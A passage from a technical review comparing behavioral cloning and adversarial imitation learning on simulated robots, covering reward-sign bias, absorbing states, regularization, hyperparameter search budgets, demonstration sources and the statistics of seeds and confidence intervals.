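- log D − log(1 − D), AIRL's reward, which can have either sign;
- −h·exp(h), where h is AIRL's reward. This formula, known as FAIRL, did so much worse in the first sweep that the second left it out.

The reward's sign matters when episodes can end early. An always-positive reward favors staying upright. This is how an agent with Kostrikov and colleagues' frozen discriminator beat behavioral cloning on Hopper. An always-negative reward encourages falling over, because that ends the penalties.

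A positive reward can also keep an agent from finishing a task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked through a case with a perfect discriminator that pays 1 for an expert action and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent has followed the expert to the last step before the goal. Finishing pays 1 and ends the episode. The agent can instead alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever, collecting 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With discount factor γ, this is worth

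γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99 the sum is about 50, so the agent gets far more reward by never finishing. Loitering yields more reward than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, which is true in almost every practical setting. Kostrikov and colleagues saw this kind of failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly. With GAIL's positive reward, the agent failed completely, even though it had 600 complete human demonstrations.

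Their remedy, part of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, is an absorbing state. When an episode ends, the program adds a move to a special state that leads only to itself, marked by an extra bit in the input. It does this to the expert's recordings as well as to the learner's experience, so the discriminator can learn how expert-like it is to have stopped. Ending an episode is then worth

γ·r_end / (1 − γ),

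where r_end is the learned reward in the absorbing state, instead of zero. An untrained discriminator would pay 0.69 per step after a fall as well as before it, so staying upright would earn nothing extra. Once trained, the discriminator can give a low reward for stopping if the learner falls more often than the expert, and a high one if the expert finishes sooner.

Five of Orsini and colleagues' tasks (Hopper, Walker, Ant, Humanoid and pen) have episodes of variable length, and longer episodes are associated with better behavior. GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks when absorbing states were not used, but adding them removed its advantage. AIRL's reward then performed best on every task with machine-generated demonstrations, and the always-negative reward was only slightly worse. Orsini and colleagues conclude that, without absorbing states, the sign of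 the reward drives much of the learning, rather than imitation of the expert.

This weakens part of the early evidence against cloning. Ho and Ermon used the positive reward without absorbing states, so some of GAIL's lead on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid may have come from a built-in bias toward staying upright, which cloning lacks. The bias can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, though, where episodes don't end early and GAIL led by about 1.05 on the normalized scale with four trajectories.

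*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that absorbing states require a change to the environment's software, and Jena and colleagues add that this may be impossible on a real system. A single absorbing state also can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. Their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic settled on poor policies in worlds of this kind. They had rewritten it to use only fresh experience and ran three seeds, so the original might do better.

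Jena and colleagues recommend AIRL's formula instead, because it can reward expert actions and penalize others. They show that with a perfect discriminator, an agent gains nothing by prolonging an episode or ending it early. Kostrikov and colleagues had already raised the practical objection that the formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the policy is easy to tell from an expert. Agents therefore learn to end the episode before they learn anything else. The two accounts are compatible, since Jena and colleagues' argument applies to an agent that can already follow the expert.

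### A reward found by automated search

Later evidence comes from Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They had a language model write and recombine reward formulas, trained agents with 200 candidates on one small video game, and kept those whose agents stayed closest to the expert's behavior. The winner was

r(h) = 0.5 · sigmoid(h) · (tanh(h) + 1),

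which always lies between 0 and 1. For a pair with h = −2, typical of near-random behavior, this pays about 0.002, while GAIL's formula pays 0.13. The new reward still can't penalize an agent for staying alive, but it pays almost nothing for staying alive badly.

The researchers averaged over 16 seeds and used the same hyperparameters for every formula. On two games not used in the search, the new formula clearly beat the established ones. AIRL's formula did poorly there, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to negative rewards that encourage agents to end episodes early. On the MuJoCo robots, the researchers fixed every episode at 1,000 steps, so the sign of the reward could no longer favor longer or shorter episodes. The new formula still had the highest mean, but its median was slightly below that of AIRL's formula.

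This fits Orsini and colleagues' finding that the ranking of reward formulas depends on how episodes end. Some of the new formula's advantage on the games may come from the same bias, though Chirra and colleagues did not test it with absorbing states. The search budgets were also unequal, because the new formula was the best of 200 candidates. The shared settings may not have suited every rival either.

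### Settings that depend on each other

A discriminator that separates expert from learner too easily gives the policy little guidance, so researchers usually regularize it. The study compared seven ways to do this. Some were designed for adversarial training, such as spectral normalization, which rescales each weight matrix so that the output can't change faster than the input. Others come from ordinary supervised learning, such as weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

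Spectral normalization did best overall, but dropout and weight decay were close behind and about as good as the gradient penalty, a common choice in adversarial imitation. Orsini and colleagues had not seen dropout or weight decay used this way before. The weight decay coefficient that worked was 10, far above typical values, and the dropout that worked removed half the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. Both settings were unusual, so a researcher who tried only the customary values might have dismissed both methods.

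The best learning rate for the discriminator depended on the regularizer. With no regularizer, or with one that changed only the loss, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the reinforcement learning algorithm. The other regularizers worked over a wide range of rates. If a researcher tunes the learning rate with a gradient penalty and then removes the penalty without retuning, the score may collapse and the penalty will seem indispensable, even though a much lower rate might have made the penalty unnecessary.

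According to Orsini and colleagues, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis had concluded from a single configuration that adversarial imitation with stored experience needs a gradient penalty. Orsini and colleagues took the best settings from their sweep, retuned the learning rate and normalization for each regularizer, and ran 30 seeds. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, agents did very well without a regularizer on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, which the earlier study had also used. Regularization mattered more on Humanoid and the Adroit tasks. On Ant, the effect of the regularizer also depended on observation normalization.

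There is now some theory in favor of regularization. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives conditions under which regularizing both the reward and the policy makes the error fall faster as demonstrations and environment steps accumulate. It doesn't tell a researcher which regularizer to use, and the ranking from the 2021 study may not carry over to other tasks. Chirra and colleagues tried five options on three small games, with hyperparameters from Orsini and colleagues, and obtained these average normalized scores:

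| Discriminator regularizer | GAIL's reward | Reward found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalization was the best option in the 2021 study but by far the worst for GAIL here. Which reward does better also depends on the regularizer, so a paper that tested only one regularizer could have found either reward to be better. The search used one of the three games, which may favor the new reward.

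If the best learning rate, stopping time and weight decay for a cloning baseline also depend on one another, changing only one of them and finding no benefit doesn't show that the baseline is well tuned.

### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon had suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save environment steps. Orsini and colleagues tested this with 100,000 cloning updates before adversarial training. The cloned policy started out much better than a random one but usually soon got worse. The overall gain was very small on most tasks, even though their scoring rewards a head start. They blame the critic and the discriminator, which still had random weights and pushed the policy in arbitrary directions.

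*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on eight other simulated control tasks. Agents that started with a cloned policy learned about as fast as agents that didn't, and less steadily on two tasks. To explain this, the researchers split a bound on the final loss into parts. Cloning shrinks the part that depends on how far the initial policy is from the expert's. Another part depends on how badly the initial reward misjudges the gap between the expert and the initial policy, and that reward is still random when only the policy is cloned.

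Their solution gets a starting reward from the same cloned policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s).

For an expert that balances reward against randomness in its actions, the log-probability of an action equals the true reward plus a shaping term. Adversarial training needs the difference in value between two policies, which shaping does not change. Using the cloned policy to evaluate single actions also avoids most compounding errors, because the policy does not have to stay on course for a whole episode.

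With both the policy and the reward initialized this way, agents learned faster and more steadily than with no pretraining or a cloned policy alone. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the experiments used three seeds. Still, the result revises the 2021 finding by showing that cloning can speed up adversarial imitation if it also supplies the initial reward. In such a hybrid, better cloning may improve both the adversarial method and the cloning baseline.

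### Human and machine demonstrations

Almost all the comparisons of cloning with GAIL use demonstrations from a trained agent. On the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues could compare these with recordings of people, and the best settings differed:

| Choice | Machine-generated demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions | States without actions |
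| Discriminator | Larger, with a higher learning rate | Smaller, with a lower learning rate |
| Benefit from regularization | Smaller | Larger |

People are less consistent than trained networks. In the same state, a person may sometimes pause to think and sometimes make the right move. Orsini and colleagues suspect that discriminators overfit more easily to such habits. Pauses could also harm a cloned policy trained on squared error, because it would learn the average of waiting and moving, but the study includes no cloned policies and so can't test this.

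The choice of reward may reflect how people recorded these tasks. They stopped when they considered the task done, but the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may be unable to visit the same states in the same proportions. With an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, AIRL's reward minimizes the KL divergence from agent to expert, which becomes infinite if the agent enters a state the expert never visits, whereas GAIL's reward minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a finite maximum. Orsini and colleagues think this limit helps when an exact match is impossible.

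The scores on these tasks must also be interpreted carefully, because people earned lower returns than the trained agents did. On the door task, the human demonstrations had an average return of 796, and the machine demonstrations averaged 2,882. The best of the 25,334 configurations scored 3.73 on that task with human demonstrations, a return of about 3,100, and the best on the hammer task scored 5.55. Agents that earn several times the demonstrator's return are not copying the demonstrator closely, and choosing them by environment return favors skill at the task over faithful imitation.

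Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks with an unusual stopping rule can't establish how human data differs in general. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports that the standard imitation baselines appeared unable to learn from human demonstrations at all in a three-seed test on a simulated lunar lander. Human data can also be easier to learn from. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) trained robot policies by supervised learning on equal numbers of successful human and synthetic demonstrations. Policies trained on the human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for those trained on the synthetic ones, which came from an automatic generator rather than a trained agent. The robot moved differently in the two sets, and a two-line change to the generator's configuration brought the original model's loss on the synthetic data slightly below its loss on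 the human data.

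## Which method wins when each gets the same search budget?

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank compared behavioral cloning with several reward-learning methods, giving each method the same number of hyperparameter trials. They published two versions of the comparison, with different conclusions. In 2021, they found cloning competitive and advised readers to try non-adversarial methods first. In 2023, GAIL had the highest return in most tests, and cloning was far behind when there were few demonstrations. Two newer comparisons, one on a two-armed robot and one on a table game, also report a hyperparameter search for cloning.

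### The 2021 version

For the first version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used tasks from PyBullet, another physics simulator, and PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. The demonstrations came from a dataset labeled "medium", from which they kept every 20th step. In the public D4RL collection, this label means the recorded agent performed about half as well as the expert, according to *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023). They gave each method 20 trials, chose settings separately for each task, and ran five seeds.

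On Hopper, cloning had a return of 1,006 and GAIL 13. The best method overall was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which replaces GAIL's discriminator with a fixed formula for the similarity between two state-action pairs. Its reward is

r(s, a) = average similarity to the expert's pairs − average similarity to the learner's own pairs.

GMMIL therefore has no second network to train, and the policy never faces a discriminator that has become too good.

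GAIL's return of 13 looks like a failure to train. Orsini and colleagues found that most random configurations of adversarial imitation fail on the harder tasks, so twenty trials with PPO may not have included a configuration that worked.

### The 2023 version

For the second version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank moved to four MuJoCo robots and complete expert trajectories from D4RL. They tuned separately for 5, 10 and 25 trajectories, with 30 trials each time, then trained each chosen configuration with ten seeds. Every reward-learning method used SAC and trained for a million environment steps. The returns below are interquartile means.

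| Task | Cloning, 5 trajectories | GAIL, 5 | Cloning, 10 | GAIL, 10 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 | 5,439 | 2,179 | 5,368 | 4,698 | 5,558 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 | 11,239 | 184 | 11,571 | 5,551 | 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 | 3,518 | 1,139 | 3,581 | 3,272 | 3,468 |
| Walker | 909 | 5,110 | 4,688 | 5,042 | 4,956 | 5,056 |

GAIL beat cloning in all 12 comparisons and had the highest return of any method in nine of them. With five trajectories, cloning earned at most a fifth of GAIL's return. With 25, it earned 98% of GAIL's return on Walker, 94% on Hopper, and 85% on Ant, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. The confidence intervals overlap on Hopper. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank call cloning a strong baseline when data is plentiful and recommend that researchers always include it.

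PWIL, which is not adversarial and computes its reward from a distance to the expert's pairs, also beat cloning by wide margins on every task with five trajectories. A third method, AdRIL, gives expert pairs a fixed positive reward, the current policy's pairs zero and older policies' pairs a negative reward. It had the highest return on Hopper at every dataset size. On the other tasks, its return was within 6% of GAIL's with 25 trajectories, but with five it was only 169 on Walker and 37 on HalfCheetah.

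GMMIL, the best method in 2021, had returns between −8 and 1,325 this time. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had modified GMMIL, RED and DRIL to learn from stored experience, and they could not get any of the three to work well. They had trained the original versions successfully on fresh experience in an early version of their software, and they suspect a fundamental problem with the switch to stored experience. The learned reward rose during these failed runs as it does in successful ones, so a user without access to the environment return would have had no warning.

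### Why the conclusions changed

The two versions differ in almost everything that could affect the ranking:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Demonstrations | "Medium" data, every 20th step | Expert data, complete trajectories |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | SAC |
| Trials per method | 20 | 30 for each number of trajectories |
| Settings | Chosen for each task | One configuration for all four tasks |
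| Seeds | 5 | 10 |

Complete trajectories should have helped cloning, so something else must have helped GAIL more or hurt cloning. SAC is a likely candidate, because cloning uses no reinforcement learning and gains nothing from a better RL algorithm. GMMIL's collapse also suggests that the choice of algorithm matters a lot. But the simulator and the demonstrations also changed, and no experiment in either version varies only one of these choices. Running SAC on the 2021 tasks and data would help separate their effects.

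In the 2023 comparison, "GAIL" also covers more than the algorithm Ho and Ermon published. The search could use the reward formula from GAIL, AIRL or FAIRL, one of three discriminator losses, and several kinds of regularization. It could also add AIRL's shaping term or subtract the log-probability of the learner's action. The result therefore shows that the best of many adversarial variants beat cloning, which is a different claim from the 2016 paper's.

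### What an equal number of trials leaves unequal

Both versions count the budget in trials, but trials take much longer for some methods than for others. In the 2021 version, training took 18 seconds for cloning and 2,653 seconds for GAIL. Twenty GAIL trials therefore took almost 15 hours, enough time for about 2,900 cloning trials. How much cloning would gain from those extra trials depends on how rare its good configurations are. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 20 trials has an expected score of 0.95. If only one configuration in 100 works well, 20 trials have an 18% chance of including one, while 2,900 almost certainly would.

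The difference in environment steps is even larger. A GAIL search in the 2023 version used 30 trials on four tasks with a million steps each, or 120 million steps for each number of trajectories. A robot making 50 decisions a second would take four weeks to complete them. Cloning needs no environment steps for training, though the researchers still had to run each candidate to measure its return.

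The methods also differed in the size of their search spaces, with between 7 and 18 hyperparameters each. If each hyperparameter had only two possible values, the smallest space would contain 128 configurations and the largest 262,144, so 30 trials could cover almost a quarter of the first and about 0.01% of the second. Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, which makes better use of the trials but does not remove the difference. However, GAIL had an advantage that the budget does not include, because the researchers took many of its options from the study by Orsini and colleagues, who had trained half a million agents.

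It is also not completely clear that cloning got its 30 tuning trials. The paper says "each algorithm" got them, but its total of 2,880 trained agents matches six methods without cloning (6 methods × 3 dataset sizes × 4 tasks × 40 runs, with 30 runs for tuning and ten for the final results). Including cloning would bring the total to 3,360. The researchers probably did tune cloning, since their software can run the same search for it.

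### One configuration for four robots

The search had to find a single configuration for all four robots, and it ranked configurations by their lowest return on any robot. This protects against configurations that fail on one robot, but it can rule out ones that do much better on the others. Suppose one cloning configuration scores 600 on Ant, 100 on HalfCheetah, 700 on Hopper and 900 on Walker, while another scores 3,000, 90, 3,000 and 4,500. The search would rank the first higher because its lowest return is 100, compared with 90 for the second.

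Something like this may have happened to cloning. With 5 and 10 trajectories, its return on HalfCheetah was 52 and 184, both with confidence intervals of more than 150 in each direction. If no configuration did much better, the search chose largely by noise on HalfCheetah, and results on the other three robots did not affect the choice. GAIL did not have this problem because its chosen configurations worked on all four robots. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank acknowledge that the rule leads to suboptimal settings for individual tasks.

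Results from Hussenot and colleagues suggest the opposite, since shared settings lowered the performance of adversarial imitation more than that of cloning. But their nine tasks included robot hands, and they picked the shared settings by average score. Nobody has rerun the 2023 benchmark with settings chosen separately for each task, so the effect of its worst-task rule is unknown.

### The conflict over few demonstrations

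The 2023 results are hard to reconcile with the finding that regularized cloning nearly matches the expert after a single trajectory. D4RL's experts have average returns of 10,656 on HalfCheetah, 3,511 on Hopper and 4,921 on Walker, according to *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*. With five complete trajectories, cloning earned 0.5%, 20% and 18% of that. The two studies also differed in the following ways:

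| | Li and colleagues | Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectories | 1 | 5, 10 or 25 |
| Experts | Ho and Ermon's, trained with TRPO | D4RL's, trained with SAC |
| Cloned policy | Outputs one action | Same network design as SAC's policy |
| Regularization | Weight decay | An optimizer with built-in weight decay; strength for cloning not given |
| Choice of settings | Not reported | Return on the worst of four tasks |

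**Skill of the expert.** A very skilled expert may be harder to copy, which could explain part of the gap on HalfCheetah. With 25 demonstrations, Spencer and colleagues' cloned policies matched an expert whose return was 4,487. Cloning earned a higher return, 5,551, from the same number of demonstrations in the 2023 benchmark, but the expert's return there was more than twice that of Spencer and colleagues' expert. This explanation fails on Walker, where Ho and Ermon's expert had an average return of 6,717, compared with 4,921 for D4RL's. By this measure, Li and colleagues' policy had the better expert to copy.

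Two experts with the same return can move differently, depending on the algorithm that trained them. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from four kinds of experts. ValueDICE learned quickly from experts trained with TRPO and did worse with the others. With an expert trained with DDPG, it stopped improving after 50,000 steps and never reached the expert's level. Ho and Ermon's demonstrations, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for ValueDICE and Li and colleagues used for cloning, also came from experts trained with TRPO. The favorable results for cloning may therefore depend on demonstrations that are easy to imitate, but this evidence is indirect because the 2021 experiment did not include cloning.

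SAC trains a policy that draws its actions at random around a mean, and a researcher can record either the random actions or only the means. The D4RL data apparently contains the random actions, since *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) follows D4RL's procedure "except for the policy's variance", which it sets to zero. A cloning network that fits a few trajectories closely will also copy the noise. The noise averages out with more trajectories. The mean of n independent actions in similar states has an error proportional to 1/√n, so going from 5 to 25 trajectories would cut the error by a little more than half. This fits cloning's steep improvement with more data.

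*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) avoided noise in the expert actions by recording only the mean actions of its SAC experts. Its cloning results were still unstable, even with 900 training trajectories, so noise-free actions don't guarantee a steady score. Noise may also not distinguish *D2-Imitation* from Ho and Ermon's study, since *D2-Imitation* describes its TRPO experts as stochastic and Ho and Ermon's recordings may contain the same kind of noise. None of these papers trained cloning on the same expert with and without the noise.

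Regularization and the form of the policy's output are the only explanations that researchers have tested with cloning itself. In Li and colleagues' experiments, weight decay helped cloning, and having one network learn both the mean and the spread of the actions hurt it. The cloned policies in the 2023 benchmark may have had this weakness, because they shared the design of SAC's policy, which outputs a distribution. However, the tests cover only the older demonstrations and do not show that changing the regularization or the output would fix cloning's poor results on D4RL.

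In Hussenot and colleagues' study, behavioral cloning reached a normalized score of 0.55 with 11 complete trajectories and settings chosen for HalfCheetah. The cloned policy in the 2023 benchmark, trained on ten trajectories with settings shared across tasks, earned about 2% of its expert's return. Tuning may explain some of this difference, but the experts and training procedures also differed.

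The missing experiment, which would take little compute, is to train Li and colleagues' cloned policy, with its single output and weight decay, on one and on five of the D4RL trajectories. If the policy came close to the expert, the low scores in 2023 would mostly reflect how cloning was set up. If it failed, the demonstrations would be the likelier cause.

Low scores for cloning still appear in newer work. Chirra and colleagues compared it with adversarial imitation that used their automatically discovered reward. On a scale where the expert is near 1, cloning scored 0.23 on Ant, 0.09 on HalfCheetah, 0.23 on Hopper and 0.04 on Walker, while the adversarial method scored at least 0.88 on each. For this comparison, they report four seeds and describe no hyperparameter search for cloning. IQ-Learn, a newer method that avoids adversarial training, averaged lower than cloning on each of the four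 tasks, although they ran its official code.

### A task for two robot arms

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* studies the same question in precise assembly rather than in running robots. Two simulated arms must pick up a part with four holes and push it onto four pegs, with about a millimeter to spare. The demonstrations came from a scripted controller that followed recorded paths and then aligned the part.

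The researchers tuned both methods with Optuna, a library that automates hyperparameter searches. For cloning, they varied eight hyperparameters, including two penalties on large weights, which makes 1,296 possible configurations. For GAIL, they used Ho and Ermon's original algorithm with TRPO and varied about a dozen hyperparameters. They report the search ranges but not the number of trials for either method, so readers cannot check whether the budgets were equal. They selected configurations by environment reward, and for each final policy they reported the best of ten evaluations during training.

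They also tested every method after adding random errors to the actions and observations. The scores are averages over ten policies on a standardized scale, on which the expert scores 0.40:

| Method | No added noise, 50 demonstrations | No added noise, 200 | High noise, 50 | High noise, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.36 | 0.43 | −2.43 | −0.55 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Action Chunking Transformer | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
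| Diffusion Policy | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Without added noise, tuned cloning matched GAIL when it had 200 demonstrations and was slightly behind with 50. With high noise, cloning failed while GAIL was unaffected. The last two methods in the table did as well as GAIL without its learned reward or its practice in the environment. They learn by copying recorded actions, as plain cloning does, but they receive several past observations and output several actions at once. The same two changes can also improve plain cloning in noisy environments. The gap under noise therefore depends at least partly on the design of the policy, which the search for plain cloning did not include.

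The researchers also ran the search only in the noise-free environment with 200 demonstrations. Cloning may need stronger regularization with fewer or noisier demonstrations, and its worst scores come from the conditions least like those used for tuning.

GAIL scored well only with careful settings. When the researchers changed each method's numerical hyperparameters by 15% in various combinations, GAIL's average score fell to −1.35, while cloning's stayed at 0.35, above the expert's 0.29 on that test's scale. They expect GAIL to improve with a longer time limit, but it already needed 128,000 practice episodes and about two days for each policy, whereas other methods took hours or less. For someone who can run only a few trials, cloning with a history of observations would be the safer choice on this task.

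### A table game with up to five million steps

In *KlaskTron-IL*, two robot-driven pegs play a ball game against each other, so the opponent can push a policy into states missing from its demonstrations. The researchers tuned behavioral cloning with Optuna and report the chosen learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but not the ranges searched or the number of trials.

They then trained cloned policies on 80,000, 250,000, one million and five million steps of play by a PPO agent, with five seeds for each amount. The policies could predict 44% of the variation in the agent's unseen actions with the least data and 67% with the most. Yet their results in play stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the PPO agent's.

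The researchers attribute this to compounding errors, and tests on the physical robot offer some support. In a short session against a person, the policy trained on five million steps engaged the ball 31% less often than the PPO agent. It was also slower to return to the ball after losing contact.

However, the cloned network had only two layers of 64 units, and a third of the variation in the actions was still unexplained after five million steps. If the network is too small to represent the PPO agent's policy, more data can't make it match that policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the test with other architectures or hyperparameters. They also don't report retuning for each amount of data, although the best settings for 80,000 steps may not suit five million.

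The gap is small and hard to measure. In games between copies of a cloned policy, each side scored about once in ten episodes. At that rate, the average goal difference per episode over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.014, nearly as large as the gap. Playing five sets of 1,000 episodes would reduce the standard error to about 0.006, but an improvement that closed a third of the gap could still easily go unnoticed.

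The paper reports a hyperparameter search for behavioral cloning but none for GAIL. The researchers added several measures to stabilize GAIL, such as pausing the discriminator's training when it became too accurate, but they give results for one configuration. In direct games, GAIL scored about 1.36 goals for every goal by the cloned policy. This isn't clean evidence for GAIL, because it could move its peg much faster than the cloned policy did, although the cloned policy had the benefit of the search. The paper tests only one trained policy per method, so its three repeated evaluations don't measure how much the score would change with a new training run.

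*GRAIL* (2026) shows that both searches can be reported briefly. It lists three learning rates and three batch sizes for cloning, and three values each of the learning rate, batch size and discount factor for GAIL, on a grid world and a simulated robot arm. Cloning therefore had at most nine combinations of these values and GAIL 27, and the search for cloning did not include weight decay.

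## How many seeds are needed to tell two methods apart?

A researcher needs about 16 runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the usual spread between training runs. Most of the imitation papers discussed so far used between 3 and 10. That can be enough to establish the very large gaps some of them report, but it is usually too few to rank a well-trained cloning baseline against a rival that scores a few percent higher.

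### What changes from seed to seed

In behavioral cloning, the seed affects only the initial weights and the order of the data, while in adversarial imitation it also affects which actions the learner tries and where its practice episodes start. Those actions and starting points change the experience that trains the discriminator and the policy, so differences between seeds can grow as training continues.

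Cloning should therefore vary less, and it often does. *Benchmark Summary*, a results page for the open-source library imitation, covers ten runs of each method on five simulated robots. The standard deviation of cloning's return was smaller than GAIL's on Hopper (0.6 against 14), Swimmer (9 against 74) and Walker (38 against 90). It was about the same on HalfCheetah and larger on Ant (180 against 148).

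Policies trained only on recordings can still vary a lot between seeds, especially on physical robots. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a pretrained robot model, on the same 50 demonstrations with four seeds. The four policies started from the same weights but succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. Error on held-out recordings may do little to predict such differences. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports four SmolVLA policies whose validation errors differed by about 1%, yet one started the arm moving in all ten attempts and another in only two.

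When every run uses the same demonstrations, the spread across seeds doesn't include variation from the choice of demonstrations. With only four trajectories, choosing a different four might change the score more than changing the seed would. A researcher can include this variation by drawing a new set of demonstrations for each run and training both methods on it.

### More episodes or more policies

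The average score of n trained policies, each tested for m episodes, has two sources of error. One is the spread between policies, σ_run, and the other is the spread between episodes of the same policy, σ_ep:

standard error = √(σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nm)).

Testing a policy for more episodes reduces only the error from variation between episodes. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 between training runs (σ_run) and 300 between episodes (σ_ep). A researcher who tests one policy for 1,000 episodes will calculate a standard error of 300/√1,000, or about 9. But as an estimate of the method's average performance, the score has a standard error of about 100, because another training run could easily differ by that much. Testing ten policies, each from a separate training run, for 100 episodes each takes the same number of episodes and reduces the standard error to about 33.

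Ho and Ermon's error bars on the larger tasks come from 50 episodes of a single policy, so they don't measure how much training runs differ. Some recent papers state this limitation explicitly, including *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which also reports three training seeds separately.

Researchers also need to consider the evaluation episodes. In *WorldToken* (2026), three evaluations of the same policy typically differed by about 3% of the average success rate, even with the same evaluation seeds. Pairs of policies trained with different seeds typically differed by about 2%, but by 25% in the worst case.

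### What "±" can mean

Papers print at least three different quantities after the "±" sign. For n runs with scores x₁ to xₙ:

- The **standard deviation** s = √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)²/(n − 1)) describes how far individual runs fall from their average. It settles at a fixed value as n grows.
- The **standard error** s/√n describes how far the average itself is likely to be from the true mean. It shrinks toward zero as n grows.
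- The **95% confidence interval** is the mean ± t · s/√n. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that s is only an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten, and close to 1.96 for a very large number.

*IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the imitation library, reports GAIL's return on Ant as 2126 ± 119. The ± is a 95% confidence interval from five seeds, with about 50 episodes per seed. Dividing 119 by 2.78 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by √5 gives the standard deviation. The last column below assumes the same standard deviation with 20 seeds.

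| Quantity after the "±" | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 96 | 96 |
| Standard error | 43 | 21 |
| 95% interval | 119 | 45 |

The same five runs could therefore appear as 2126 ± 43 in one paper and 2126 ± 119 in another. Kostrikov and colleagues report half a standard deviation, which would give 2126 ± 48. With five runs, a band of one standard error contains the true mean only about 63% of the time, so readers who mistake it for a 95% interval will be far too confident.

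Someone comparing methods needs the confidence interval, but someone who will train a single policy and use it needs to know how much individual runs vary. For the latter, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence.

### GAIL against cloning on five tasks

Gleave and colleagues' benchmark allows a direct comparison of GAIL and cloning. They modified the robots' environments so that episodes never end early, which rules out GAIL's bias toward staying upright. The last two columns below are calculated from their means and intervals.

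| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL − cloning (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 | 1953 ± 123 | 2126 ± 119 | 173 (31 to 315) | 0.023 |
| HalfCheetah | 3465 | 3446 ± 130 | 3010 ± 157 | −436 (−606 to −266) | below 0.001 |
| Hopper | 2631 | 2243 ± 20 | 2671 ± 27 | 428 (400 to 456) | below 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 298 | 283 ± 1 | 294 ± 2 | 11 (9 to 13) | below 0.001 |
| Walker | 2673 | 2512 ± 86 | 2643 ± 98 | 131 (22 to 240) | 0.024 |

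On Ant, cloning's interval runs up to 2076 and GAIL's starts at 2007. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that the difference could be chance, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the means are further apart than the sum of the half-widths, here 119 + 123 = 242. Independent errors partly cancel, however, so the standard error of the difference is

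√(42.9² + 44.3²) = 61.7.

With ten runs in total, the multiplier is 2.31, and 2.31 × 61.7 gives a half-width of 142. The observed difference of 173 is greater than 142, so it is significant at the 5% level, but it is less than 242, so the two methods' intervals still overlap. This calculation is Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, but if they do overlap, the reader has to calculate the interval for the difference.

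The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods had the same true mean, not the probability that the finding is wrong. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under reasonable assumptions, as many as 26% of findings with a p-value of 0.05 are false. They prefer an interval for the difference because it also gives the size of the effect. GAIL's lead on Ant, for example, could be as small as 31, about 1% of the expert's return, or ten times that.

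Testing five tasks also makes a false positive more likely. If the two methods were equally good on all of them, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" difference with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.01. At that threshold, GAIL's leads on Ant and Walker are no longer significant, and the corrected interval on Ant runs from −34 to 380. GAIL's leads on Hopper and Swimmer remain significant, as does cloning's lead on HalfCheetah.

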